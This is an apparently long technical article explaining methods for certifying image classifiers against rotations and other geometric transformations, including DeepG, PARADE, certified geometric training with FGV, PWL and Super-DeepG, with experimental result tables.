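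DeepG's own remedy is to split the range of angles into smaller pieces and bound each one separately. The 45-degree range in the example is already half of a 90-degree range, and the experiments use much narrower pieces. Splitting helps linear bounds more than intervals. Where the pixel's value changes smoothly with the angle, halving a piece reduces the gap between the best lines to about a quarter, because a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. An interval must cover the pixel's whole rise or fall, so its width shrinks only by half.

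### Optimal in the limit

Balunović and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best possible line as the number of samples grows. Let (w*, b*) be the sound line with the smallest average gap, and (w, b) the line that DeepG returns. For every δ > 0 there is a number N_δ such that, with high probability,

|L(w, b) − L(w*, b*)| < δ + ε whenever N > N_δ.

The words "with high probability" apply only to how tight the linear bound is. The shift makes the bound sound for any set of samples, so an unlucky draw can only loosen it. DeepG's certificates are therefore deterministic, even though the method uses random numbers.

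The theorem gives no value for N_δ, so users can't use it to choose the number of samples. It also compares DeepG only with the best single straight line for each pixel, and in the example even that line leaves a wide gap. The smallest average gap also doesn't guarantee that the verifier succeeds. DeepPoly adds its own approximation error as it carries the bounds through the network, and a line with a slightly larger gap might suit a particular network better.

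To see how many samples are enough in practice, Balunović and colleagues varied N and ε for rotations within 2 degrees combined with scaling within 5%:

| Tolerance ε | Samples N | Seconds to compute the bounds | Images certified | Average distance between the two bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.1 | 54.8% | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.2 | 96.5% | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 4.9 | 97.8% | 0.006 |
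| 0.00001 | 10,000 | 46.1 | 98.2% | 0.005 |

The first two rows use the same number of samples and differ only in the tolerance. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds a tenth of a second and raises the certified share by more than 40 percentage points. The shift includes the tolerance, so a value of 0.1 can move each line a tenth of the full brightness scale further than necessary. The last row takes almost 40 times as long as the second and certifies only 1.7 percentage points more.

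### Results on small networks

Balunović and colleagues picked 100 random test images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The attack and certification percentages in their tables are shares of the images that the network classified correctly. The networks were small, with three convolutional layers and 9,618 neurons for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and four layers and 45,216 neurons for CIFAR-10.

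They trained a separate network for each test on randomly transformed images, with adversarial training against pixel noise, which searches for the noise that raises the loss most and trains on the result. They used DeepPoly to verify the networks with both interval bounds and DeepG's bounds. Both methods used the same pieces of the parameter range, and the interval bounds were refined further so that they took roughly as long to compute as DeepG's.

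The last column of the table below gives the certified accuracy, which is DeepG's certified share multiplied by the clean accuracy. These products are estimates, because a clean accuracy such as 71.2% can't be a count out of 100 images and must come from a larger set.

| Images and transformation | Clean accuracy | Fooled by 100 random trials | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG | Certified accuracy with DeepG |
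|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 99.1% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| MNIST, shift 2 pixels each way | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 76.3% |
| MNIST, scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 33.8% |
| MNIST, shear 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 99.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 72.0% | 71.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling 20% | 91.4% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% | 64.7% |
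| Fashion-MNIST, rotation 10°, contrast 2%, brightness 0.01 | 87.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling 3%, rotation 3°, shear 2% | 87.2% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 56.6% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 71.2% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2°, shear 2% | 68.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 73.2% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 54.4% | 39.8% |

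Linear bounds give higher certified accuracy than intervals in every row, and with two or more parameters, intervals certify almost no images. For CIFAR-10 rotations, replacing intervals with DeepG raises certified accuracy from about 20% to 62.5%.

The random trials also show how many images DeepG leaves undecided. For CIFAR-10 rotations, the attack and the proof together settle all but 1.4% of the correctly classified images. The gap is much wider with more parameters. In the third row, the trials never fooled the network, but DeepG certified only 34% of the images, leaving about two thirds undecided. Some of these may have rare failures that 100 random draws missed, but loose bounds probably account for most. Splitting the parameter ranges into finer pieces would tighten the bounds, but this test has four parameters, so ten pieces per parameter would require 10,000 verifier runs per image.

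DeepG differs from interval arithmetic both in using linear bounds and in bounding the transformation as a whole rather than step by step. To separate the two effects, Balunović and colleagues also tested a method that puts linear bounds on each addition and multiplication in the transformation and carries them through step by step. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, this method certified 14% of images, compared with 0% for intervals and 90% for DeepG. For scaling within 4%, it certified 23%, compared with 0% and 75%, and for shearing within 10%, it certified 12%, compared with 0% and 38%. Most of DeepG's gain therefore comes from bounding the transformation as a whole.

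### Training for provability

A network can withstand every transformation an attacker tries and still be hard to certify. Balunović and colleagues trained the MNIST network in six ways and tested each version on shifts of up to 2 pixels in both directions. For augmentation, they shifted every training picture at random by up to 4 pixels. PGD is the adversarial training against pixel noise described above. DiffAI also defends against pixel noise, but it computes bounds over all noisy versions of a picture during training and penalises the network when these bounds allow a wrong answer.

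| Training | Clean accuracy | Fooled by random trials | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 52.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 46.5% |
| PGD | 98.9% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| DiffAI | 98.4% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 17.0% |
| PGD and augmentation | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| DiffAI and augmentation | 98.0% | 6.0% | 42.0% | 66.0% |

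Augmentation alone almost eliminates the errors found in random trials, but DeepG still certifies only 46.5% of the images. Adding PGD to augmentation raises that share to 77.0%, although PGD alone hardly helps against shifts.

The pixel region includes extra images that differ from the shifted ones by small errors in individual pixels. Balunović and colleagues therefore treat the slack in the bounds as a form of pixel noise. Augmentation trains the network to handle the shifts, and PGD trains it to tolerate this noise.

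DiffAI with augmentation is the only combination in the table that makes interval bounds useful. It lowers clean accuracy by about one point here, and by much more on harder images. Later work includes the rotations themselves in such bounds during training.

### Larger networks

Balunović and colleagues also tried DeepG on two CIFAR-10 residual networks, in which shortcuts carry values past some layers. ResNet-Tiny has 312,000 neurons and ResNet-18 has 558,000. Because these networks are difficult to certify, the experiments covered only rotations within 2 degrees.

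| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG | Certified accuracy with DeepG | Verifier time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny, PGD | 83.8% | 1.3% | 91.1% | 76.3% | 528 s |
| ResNet-18, DiffAI | 40.2% | 77.8% | 82.2% | 33.0% | 1,652 s |

The certified shares differ by only nine points, but the certified accuracy of ResNet-Tiny is more than twice as high. DiffAI training made ResNet-18 so easy to verify that even intervals can certify most of the images it classifies correctly, but it also caused the network to misclassify 60% of the test set. DeepG's tighter bounds make such restrictive training unnecessary, so ResNet-Tiny can keep its higher accuracy.

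Computing the linear bounds took 25 seconds on average, so nearly all the time went into running DeepPoly. At 528 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take two months. The smaller networks are also slow to certify when the range of angles is wide. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 test for rotations within 10 degrees, split into twenty pieces of 1 degree, and it took 40 minutes per image on an older processor with 20 cores. Their version of DeepG speeds up the computation considerably.

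### Proving that a whole region is misclassified

The same bounds can also prove that a network is wrong across a whole range of transformations. An ordinary attack finds one angle at which the network errs, and the error may vanish if the angle changes slightly. PARADE, the program Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2022) present in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, looks for a connected region of transformations and proves that the network gives a wrong answer everywhere in it.

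PARADE starts with an attack that collects many misclassified versions of one picture, all with the same wrong class. It draws a box around their parameters, such as all rotations from 6 to 9 degrees combined with scaling between 5% and 12%. The box normally also includes some transformations that the network classifies correctly, so PARADE must shrink it. DeepG bounds the pixels over the box, and DeepPoly propagates these bounds through the network. This gives, for each other class, a linear function of the parameters that is a lower bound on the wrong class's score minus that class's score. If all these functions are positive throughout the box, the network is proven to assign the wrong class to every transformation in it.

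If the smallest value is negative, say −10, PARADE cuts away part of the box where the linear function is lowest. It raises the minimum only part of the way to 0, for instance to −6.5, then recomputes the bounds and repeats. Cutting until the minimum reached 0 would guarantee that the smaller box passes, but it would remove more than necessary, because both DeepG and DeepPoly give tighter bounds on a smaller box. Each time, PARADE chooses the box with the largest log-volume among those that meet the new limit, which favours boxes with ranges of similar size for all parameters.

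Dimitrov and colleagues tested three combinations of three or four parameters on each of three networks, two for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Using the first 100 test images, they searched 392 boxes, each for one image and one wrong class. PARADE found a provably misclassified region in 356 of them. A simpler method, which cuts each box into equal pieces and verifies each piece without shrinking it, succeeded in 33, although it had about as much time or more in nearly every test. PARADE's average times ranged from 6 to 25 minutes per region.

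Dimitrov and colleagues report that for CIFAR-10 with rotations within 2.5 degrees, scaling within 10% and a slight shear, the median region contains more than 10⁵⁹⁹ misclassified images. The proof also covers pictures in DeepG's pixel region that are not transformed versions of the photograph, and these make up nearly all of the count, because three parameters stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers have only about 10²⁹ combinations.

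Earlier methods for finding robust adversarial examples sampled random transformations from a region and accepted the region if enough of them fooled the network. Dimitrov and colleagues ran such a method on one of the MNIST tests with a threshold of 90%. It found 24 regions, in which 95.5% of random transformations fooled the network on average. PARADE found 44 regions. The researchers then tested a smaller box inside each of the 24 regions, at the corner closest to the original picture, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of these boxes, fewer than half of the transformations fooled the network, and in 9 of them none did.

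## Training a network so that its rotations can be certified

DeepG looks for a proof after a network has been trained, whereas certified training methods such as DiffAI use bounds during training. For pixel noise this takes little computation, because the pixel region lets every pixel vary by up to the same amount. Rotations require a new pixel region for every picture at every training step. Yang and colleagues timed the interval algorithm of Semantify-NN at 22.8 seconds for a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 pictures. At that speed, one pass through the 50,000 training pictures would take two and a half hours, and training needs about a hundred passes.

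They therefore wrote a faster program, the fast geometric verifier (FGV), and based a training method on it, certified geometric training (CGT).

### One formula for every pixel

The four pixels around a source point are different for every rotated pixel, and the point may pass through several groups of four over a range of angles. These separate cases slow down a graphics processor, which is fast only when it applies the same operation to many numbers at once.

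FGV uses a form of bilinear interpolation that has no separate cases:

I(x, y) = Σ p(k, l) · max(0, 1 − |x − k|) · max(0, 1 − |y − l|),

where the sum runs over every pixel (k, l) of the original picture. The weight is 0 for any pixel that is at least a full row or column away from the source point. Only the nearest four contribute, with the same weights as before.

FGV replaces the angle with an interval and computes an interval for the x and y of every source point, then uses these to compute an interval for every weight. The weights depend only on the size of the picture and the range of angles, not on the brightness values, so FGV computes them once and uses them for all colour channels of all pictures in the batch. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 × 1,024 weights, about a million, but typically more than 99% of them are 0. FGV stores only the nonzero weights, multiplies them by the brightness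 values and adds up the products that belong to the same rotated pixel.

Yang and colleagues give the example of scaling a 3 by 3 pixel image by up to 2% in either direction. The source point of a corner pixel then lies between 0.98 and 1.02 pixels from the centre, both horizontally and vertically. The corner pixel's weight is between 0.96 and 1, its two neighbours each have a weight between 0 and 0.02, and the centre has a weight of at most 0.0004. For brightnesses of 0.55 at the corner, 0.50 and 0.53 at the neighbours, and 0.49 at the centre, combining these ranges gives an interval from 0.53 to 0.57. The true range is 0.53 to 0.55, because the neighbours gain weight only when the corner loses it.

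FGV processes a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images in 0.0026 seconds instead of 22.8. The GPU accounts for only part of this speedup, because FGV's algorithm is still 200 times as fast as Semantify-NN's on a CPU with one image at a time.

### Narrow pieces in place of tight bounds

For the pixel at (5, 1), FGV gives bounds of 0.57 to 1.03, which are even slightly looser than the interval bounds of 0.57 to 0.99 worked out by hand. This is because FGV's formula sums all six pixels at once instead of treating the two groups of four separately.

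FGV then carries the intervals through the network with interval arithmetic, which loosens them further. If a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the half-width of the output interval is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.

The remedy is again to split the range of angles, and intervals take so little compute that FGV can use far more pieces than DeepG. For MNIST rotations within 30 degrees, Yang and colleagues use 240 pieces of 0.25 degrees each. For CIFAR-10 rotations within 10 degrees, they use pieces of 0.0002 degrees, which make the widest pixel interval in a picture 0.00017 on average, less than a twentieth of one step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

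Splitting the range from −10 to 10 degrees into pieces 0.0002 degrees wide gives 100,000 of them, each a separate verification problem. FGV takes 0.465 seconds per image to process them all, or under 5 millionths of a second per piece. The whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images amounts to a billion problems and takes about 78 minutes. These times are averages over batches of 10,000 images that share the same weights, so a single image processed alone should take longer.

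When a transformation has several parameters, the numbers of pieces for each parameter are multiplied together. One CIFAR-10 test combines scaling within 1% and rotation within 1 degree with slight changes of contrast and brightness. It uses 400 pieces for scaling, 400 for rotation and 4 for contrast, which makes 640,000 combinations and takes 2.7 seconds per image. With pieces of the same size, scaling within 10% and rotation within 10 degrees would need 64 million combinations and four and a half minutes per image.

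### Putting the worst case into the loss

For a piece A of the range, let f̂(A) be the list containing the lowest possible score for the correct class c and the highest possible score for each other class. These bounds decide whether an image passes on A. Training normally minimises a loss ℓ(f(x), c), here the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to class c. The same loss applied to the bounds, ℓ(f̂(A), c), measures how far the image is from passing on A.

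With the range cut into K pieces A₁, …, A_K, the ideal loss would be

κ · ℓ(f(x), c) + (1 − κ) · (1/K) · Σ ℓ(f̂(Aₖ), c).

The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between clean accuracy and provability. But evaluating every piece at every step would take far too long, so CGT draws one random angle θ from the whole range for each batch and uses only a small piece around it:

L = κ · ℓ(f(g(θ)), c) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(f̂([θ − ν, θ + ν]), c).

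The term on the left corresponds to ordinary training on a randomly rotated picture g(θ), and ν is half the width of the piece. With several parameters, θ and ν are lists with one entry per parameter.

Suppose there are only two classes, and at angle θ the network gives a picture of a truck a score of 2.0 for "truck" and 0.5 for "frog". Over the piece around θ, the bounds guarantee only that "truck" scores at least 1.2 and "frog" at most 1.0, so the image is narrowly certified over this piece. The ordinary term is 0.20 and the worst-case term 0.60, so with κ = 0.5 the loss is 0.40. Training can lower it by moving the two scores further apart or by making the intervals narrower. The width of an interval depends on the absolute values of the weights, so CGT moves the network towards weights that produce narrower intervals.

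On CIFAR-10, CGT uses the ordinary loss alone for the first 30 of 120 passes. Over the next 60, ν grows from 0 to its final value and κ falls from 1 to 0.5, which leaves half the weight on ordinary accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, trace κ to interval training against pixel noise, where it originally fell to 0.

Yang and colleagues choose ν based on the widest pixel interval that a piece produces. They recommend making this interval about as large as the noise in ordinary certified training, 4/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and reducing ν if the network does poorly on held-out images. For CIFAR-10 rotations, they ended up far below this recommendation, with training pieces of 0.001 degrees and a widest interval of about an eighteenth of 4/255.

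After the first 30 passes, CGT shows the network each CIFAR-10 picture 90 more times, each time with a piece of the rotation range at most 0.001 degrees wide. Together these pieces cover less than half a percent of the 20-degree range, so training alone guarantees nothing. The certificate comes from FGV, which checks every piece of the range afterwards.

Training with the bounds adds little computation. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training set takes 6.1 seconds, compared with 5.1 seconds for training on randomly rotated images without bounds.

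### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues trained one network for each combination of transformations that Balunović and colleagues had used on these two datasets, with the same architectures. They tried to certify all 10,000 test images, while DeepG's results cover 100. The DeepG percentages below are successes out of those 100 images, so they differ by a few points from the products in the previous section.

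| Images and transformation | Clean accuracy, DeepG's network | Clean accuracy, CGT | Certified accuracy, DeepG | Certified accuracy, CGT and FGV | Seconds per image, DeepG | Seconds per image, FGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 99.1% | 99.1% | 86.0% | 94.2% | 19.1 | 0.00045 |
| MNIST, shift 2 pixels each way | 99.1% | 99.2% | 77.0% | 89.8% | 368 | 0.0090 |
| MNIST, scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 34.0% | 92.6% | 155 | 0.0048 |
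| MNIST, shear 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 99.2% | 99.1% | 72.0% | 96.3% | 71.7 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 71.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% | 63.2% | 78.2 | 0.465 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2°, shear 2% | 68.5% | 70.1% | 39.0% | 51.0% | 18.9 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 73.2% | 71.3% | 43.0% | 42.3% | 163 | 2.73 |

The MNIST results are better throughout, most of all in the third row. The CIFAR-10 results are mixed. A percentage near 65% from 100 images is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so the differences in certified accuracy for rotation alone and for the last row are too small to be meaningful. For rotation, clean accuracy clearly improves, by 9 points.

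FGV is about 42,600 times as fast as DeepG in the first row and 60 times as fast in the last. Some of the difference comes from hardware, because FGV runs on a graphics processor and DeepG doesn't. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues later ran FGV on the published CGT networks and got the same certified accuracies for rotations, 94.2% on MNIST and 63.2% on CIFAR-10.

### Does FGV work only on networks trained for it?

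The comparison with DeepG changes the training and the verifier at the same time. Yang and colleagues also kept FGV as the verifier and varied only the training:

| Training | MNIST shift, clean | MNIST shift, certified | CIFAR-10 rotation, clean | CIFAR-10 rotation, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGT | 99.2% | 89.8% | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| Augmentation and interval bounds for pixel noise | 98.5% | 82.6% | 62.2% | 46.4% |
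| Augmentation and PGD | 99.4% | 0.0% | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| Augmentation alone | 99.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% | 0.04% |

Interval training against pixel noise makes a network much easier to certify, but on CIFAR-10 it lowers clean accuracy by more than 20 points compared with augmentation alone, while CGT lowers it by only 3. The noise interval in this test was 4/255 wide for every pixel, almost 60 times the average width that CGT's training pieces produce. The noise training mostly protected the network against images that lie outside the intervals produced by small pieces of the transformation range.

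The zeros for MNIST support the objection that FGV is useful only on networks made for it. DeepG had certified 77% of images for the same shifts, on a network that also combined augmentation with PGD. On DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues found that FGV certifies at most 23% of images for rotations within 10 degrees, compared with DeepG's 65%. FGV is of little use for certifying a network that somebody else trained or one that is too expensive to retrain.

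Yang and colleagues would answer that a developer who wants a certificate usually controls the training too. They consider it more effective to train for provability, then use a fast, imprecise verifier and split the range of transformations into many pieces, than to use a precise verifier on a network not trained for provability. Their MNIST results support this strongly, and their CIFAR-10 rotation result supports it because of the higher clean accuracy. The evidence lacks a test of DeepG on the CGT networks, which would separate the effect of the training from that of the fine splitting. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues could not get DeepG to run on those networks.

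The results are also limited because each row of the table comes from a separate network, trained for exactly the transformations in that row. A deployed classifier would have to handle all of them at once.

### Clean accuracy on harder images

Yang and colleagues trained a seven-layer network, CNN7, and a larger Wide ResNet (a residual network) on 56-by-56-pixel crops from Tiny ImageNet. No deterministic method had previously certified geometric transformations on this dataset, which contains small colour photographs in 200 classes.

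| Transformation | CNN7, clean | CNN7, certified | Wide ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shear 2% | 27.3% | 18.7% | 35.5% | 25.7% |
| Scaling 2% | 26.1% | 15.2% | 33.1% | 21.3% |
| Rotation 5° | 26.0% | 13.1% | 32.2% | 17.4% |

Certification is still fast, at 0.3 seconds per image for rotations on CNN7 and 1 second on the Wide ResNet. But CNN7 misclassifies almost three quarters of the unrotated photographs. For comparison, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues took a Tiny ImageNet network with no geometric training from a 2024 verification competition and measured a clean accuracy of 59% on 100 images. The networks may differ in other ways too, so the gap may not be entirely due to CGT.

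Certified training also reduces accuracy when the perturbation is pixel noise, so rotations are not the main cause of the low accuracy. For pixel noise of 1/255, earlier certified training with the same two architectures reached clean accuracies of 21.6% and 27.8%, and certified accuracies of 12.7% and 15.9%. Kaulen and colleagues also report that, for pixel noise in general, training with interval bounds gives the best certified results even though the bounds are loose, but the networks are far less accurate on clean data than ordinary networks.

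A developer can adjust the balance between clean and certified accuracy by changing the width of the training pieces. For CIFAR-10 with rotation and shear, training pieces as narrow as the certification pieces gave 73.5% clean and 45.6% certified accuracy. Pieces twice as wide, which Yang and colleagues used for their main result, gave 70.1% and 51.0%. At three times the width, both fell, to 66.6% and 50.8%. On Tiny ImageNet with scaling, certified accuracy was still rising at the widest setting, from 9.4% to 16.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 28.5% to 25.2%.

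Yang and colleagues chose CGT's training settings by hand, so better ones may exist. For pixel noise, Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search over the settings of several training methods and often found networks that beat the published ones on both standard and certified accuracy. Newer methods for pixel noise also mix interval bounds with adversarial training, for example by bounding only a small box around the worst image that an attack finds. CGT could use such methods too, since its loss needs only some way to bound the scores over a piece.

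### Certified steering angles

The driving experiment uses road photographs from a dataset by the online school Udacity and a network that predicts a steering angle from each one. Because the output is a number instead of a class, the certificate is an interval that contains every angle the network can output when the photograph is rotated by up to 2 degrees in either direction. FGV divides this range of rotations into 4,000 pieces, bounds the output on each, and takes the smallest interval that covers all the bounds.

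The worst-case term of the loss changes accordingly. Let s be the steering angle in the dataset, and let a and b be the lower and upper bounds on the network's output over the sampled piece. The loss is then

L = κ · (f(g(θ)) − s)² + (1 − κ) · ½ · ((a − s)² + (b − s)²),

which pulls both ends of the interval towards the correct angle. Yang and colleagues compared CGT with ordinary training on rotated pictures and with dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting.

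| Training | Average error without rotation | Average width of the certified interval | Certified average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 6.07° | 180° | 97.56° |
| Augmentation and dropout | 4.85° | 178° | 96.65° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 5.43° | 8.05° |

Without CGT, the interval bounds allow practically any steering angle from −90 to 90 degrees, so they can't rule out bad steering on tilted pictures, though the networks may still steer well. With CGT, the interval is about 5 degrees wide, and the ordinary error is also lower than with augmentation alone. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower error to the interval bounds, which they say reduce overfitting much as dropout does.

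The certified error is the average error of the lower bounds or of the upper bounds, whichever is larger. Taking the worse bound for each picture and then averaging could give more than 8.05 degrees. An average can also hide dangerous errors on individual pictures, and a bound on the steering angle doesn't show whether the car stays in its lane.

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) makes that last connection for simulated roads. A constant steering error of Δ radians moves a car sideways by v²T²Δ/(2L) after T seconds, where v is its speed and L the distance between its axles. At 20 miles per hour, with 0.67 metres of room on either side, the paper derives a limit of 0.84 degrees for an error lasting just under two seconds. This limit doesn't apply directly to the Udacity network, whose angles may be those of the steering wheel rather than the road wheels.

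Ghalan and colleagues compute bounds on a network's steering output under fog, darkness and low sun rather than under rotation, using a single parameter that blends a clear view into a degraded one. Checking only the recorded conditions would have passed a network whose worst case lay at a blend strength between them.

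## Two successors of DeepG, one tighter and one faster

DeepG can certify networks that were not trained for its bounds, but it is slow, and its single straight lines fit badly where a pixel's brightness curves with the angle. Two later methods keep its three steps: fitting lines to sampled angles, bounding the largest violation and shifting the lines. The piecewise linear (PWL) method of Batten and colleagues uses bent lines, which follow the curve more closely. Super-DeepG, by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, keeps the straight lines but computes them much faster on a graphics processor.

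### Bending the bound

PWL encloses a pixel's brightness q(φ) between several lines on each side:

max(w₁φ + b₁, w₂φ + b₂, …) ≤ q(φ) ≤ min(u₁φ + c₁, u₂φ + c₂, …).

If two lines both lie above a curve, the lower of the two at each angle also lies above the curve and is at least as close to it as either line alone.

The pixel from the DeepG example shows the effect. The best single upper line through its five samples was 1.02 − 0.25φ, which is far too high at the right end. A second line, 1.665 − 1.75φ, passes through the last two samples:

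| Angle φ | Brightness of the pixel | One upper line | Lower of the two upper lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

The average gap at the samples falls from 0.105 to 0.003. A second lower line wouldn't tighten the lower bound here, because the pixel's curve bulges upwards and any line that touches the middle of the curve from below would be above it at one of the ends. In general, the region between the bounds is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. With more pieces, the bounds approach the smallest convex region around the curve, which is the tightest they can get.

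The best lines and the best bend position depend on each other, so it is hard to find both at once. Batten and colleagues therefore fix the bend first. They compute DeepG's single lines and put the bend of the upper bound at the sample where the lower line is furthest from the curve. In the example, this sample is φ = 0.4, where the gap between the curve and the lower line 1.07 − 0.9φ is 0.21. They place a bend in the lower bound the same way, using the upper line.

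A separate linear program then fits each piece. The program minimises the average gap over the samples on that piece's side of the bend, but the line must bound the samples on both sides. Otherwise the left line could drop below the curve to the right of the bend, and the minimum of the two lines would be too low there. Batten and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best pair of lines if the bend is in the right place, but their rule for placing the bend doesn't guarantee that it is.

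All the experiments use two pieces. The appendix describes bounding each pixel with a bent line on one side and DeepG's single straight line on the other.

The bent bound still has to be made sound. In the example, the second upper line gives 0.29 at 45 degrees, but the pixel's brightness there is 0.30. PWL finds the largest violation with the same kind of branch-and-bound search as DeepG. It searches each piece only over the angles where that piece forms the bound, so the search takes about as long as it would for one straight line.

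### A verifier that can use the extra lines

DeepPoly and CROWN work with one lower and one upper linear expression for each pixel. With two upper lines, they could use only one and would lose the advantage of the bend. Batten and colleagues instead use a verifier called VENUS, which translates the whole problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear inequalities in which some of the unknowns can only be 0 or 1. An extra line for a pixel adds one inequality.

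VENUS also models the network more precisely than DeepPoly does. DeepPoly encloses the graph of a ReLU between two straight lines, while VENUS represents the graph exactly, using a 0-or-1 variable to choose between its two straight halves. This takes more computing time, because each ReLU whose input may have either sign doubles the number of combinations that the solver may have to consider. In their main experiment, Batten and colleagues stopped each run after 30 minutes.

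### What the second piece adds

That experiment used VENUS with both kinds of bounds, so only the bend differs. It covered 50 random MNIST images and three networks from a 2020 verification competition, with a single piece for the whole parameter range. The table gives the share of images proved robust and the average time:

| Network and transformation | Proved with single lines | Proved with PWL | Seconds, single lines | Seconds, PWL |
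|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, rotation 10° | 20% | 48% | 1,447 | 1,044 |
| Convolutional, shear 0.2 | 18% | 50% | 1,548 | 1,044 |
| Convolutional, scaling 1.3 | 0% | 10% | 1,750 | 1,663 |
| Convolutional, shift 0.15 | 0% | 32% | 1,767 | 1,397 |
| 6 fully connected layers, rotation 15° | 0% | 2% | 1,602 | 1,253 |
| 2 fully connected layers, rotation 5° | 26% | 28% | 0.7 | 3.7 |

Batten and colleagues claim to resolve up to 32% more cases than existing approaches. This matches a gain of 32 percentage points for shears and shifts on the convolutional network, or 16 of the 50 images in each test. There they compare against their own single-line bounds and VENUS, not DeepG as published.

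PWL is also faster on the two larger networks, because the tighter region often lets the solver finish before the time limit. The two-layer network gains little because its ranges are so small that the pixel curves are nearly straight. The extra inequalities make its runs 5 to 46 times as long.

The experiment also counts images for which VENUS found a counterexample, including some that are actually robust. For shears on the two-layer network, VENUS reported counterexamples for 80% of all images when it used single lines, yet it proved 26% of all images robust when it used PWL. These shares add up to 106%, so at least three images are in both groups. Their counterexamples must be pictures that lie in the looser pixel region but that no shear produces.

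Batten and colleagues also repeated two of DeepG's original tests, with the range split into pieces. They report the certified share of correct images:

| Images and transformation | DeepG with DeepPoly | Single lines with VENUS | PWL with VENUS | Seconds per image, PWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.9% | 28.3 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2°, shear 2% | 54.2% | 65.0% | 66.0% | 204.9 |

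Most of the improvement over DeepG comes from VENUS. On MNIST, the three percentages correspond to 86, 89 and 91 of the 98 images that count, so changing the verifier adds three images and the bend adds two. On CIFAR-10, the bend adds only one of the twelve percentage points. Batten and colleagues point this out and explain that the narrower pieces leave less curvature for the bend to follow.

### A formula in place of the linear program

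Super-DeepG instead keeps DeepG's single lines and computes them faster. DeepG solves a separate linear program for each of the thousands of lines an image needs. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues replace the solver with a formula that a graphics processor can apply to all pixels at once.

The formula follows from a short proof that the best lower line must touch at least one sample. Suppose a line lies below every sample and its smallest gap is δ > 0. Moving it up by δ/2 keeps it below every sample and shrinks its average gap by δ/2, so the original line was not the best one.

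Now suppose the line touches sample p, at angle φₚ with brightness qₚ, and has slope A. Its average gap is

q̄ − qₚ + A·(φₚ − φ̄),

where q̄ and φ̄ are the averages over all samples. Only the last term depends on the slope. If φₚ is to the right of the average angle, the best slope is the smallest one allowed, and if φₚ is to the left, it is the largest.

Each other sample k limits A through the slope of the line that joins it to p, (qₚ − qₖ)/(φₚ − φₖ). For the line through p to stay below sample k, A must be at least this slope if k is to the left of p, and at most this slope if k is to the right. The best A is the largest of the slopes to the left if φₚ ≥ φ̄, and the smallest of the slopes to the right otherwise. If the resulting line is above any sample, no line through p works and the program drops p. It tries every sample as p and keeps the line with the smallest average gap, which is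 also the linear program's optimum.

Three samples from the example are enough to try this by hand: 0.98 at φ = 0.1, 0.79 at φ = 0.5 and 0.44 at φ = 0.7. Their average angle is 0.43.

| Sample that the line touches | Slope at least | Slope at most | Resulting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.1 | no limit | −0.9 | 1.07 − 0.9φ |
| φ = 0.5 | −0.475 | −1.75 | none |
| φ = 0.7 | −0.9 | no limit | 1.07 − 0.9φ |

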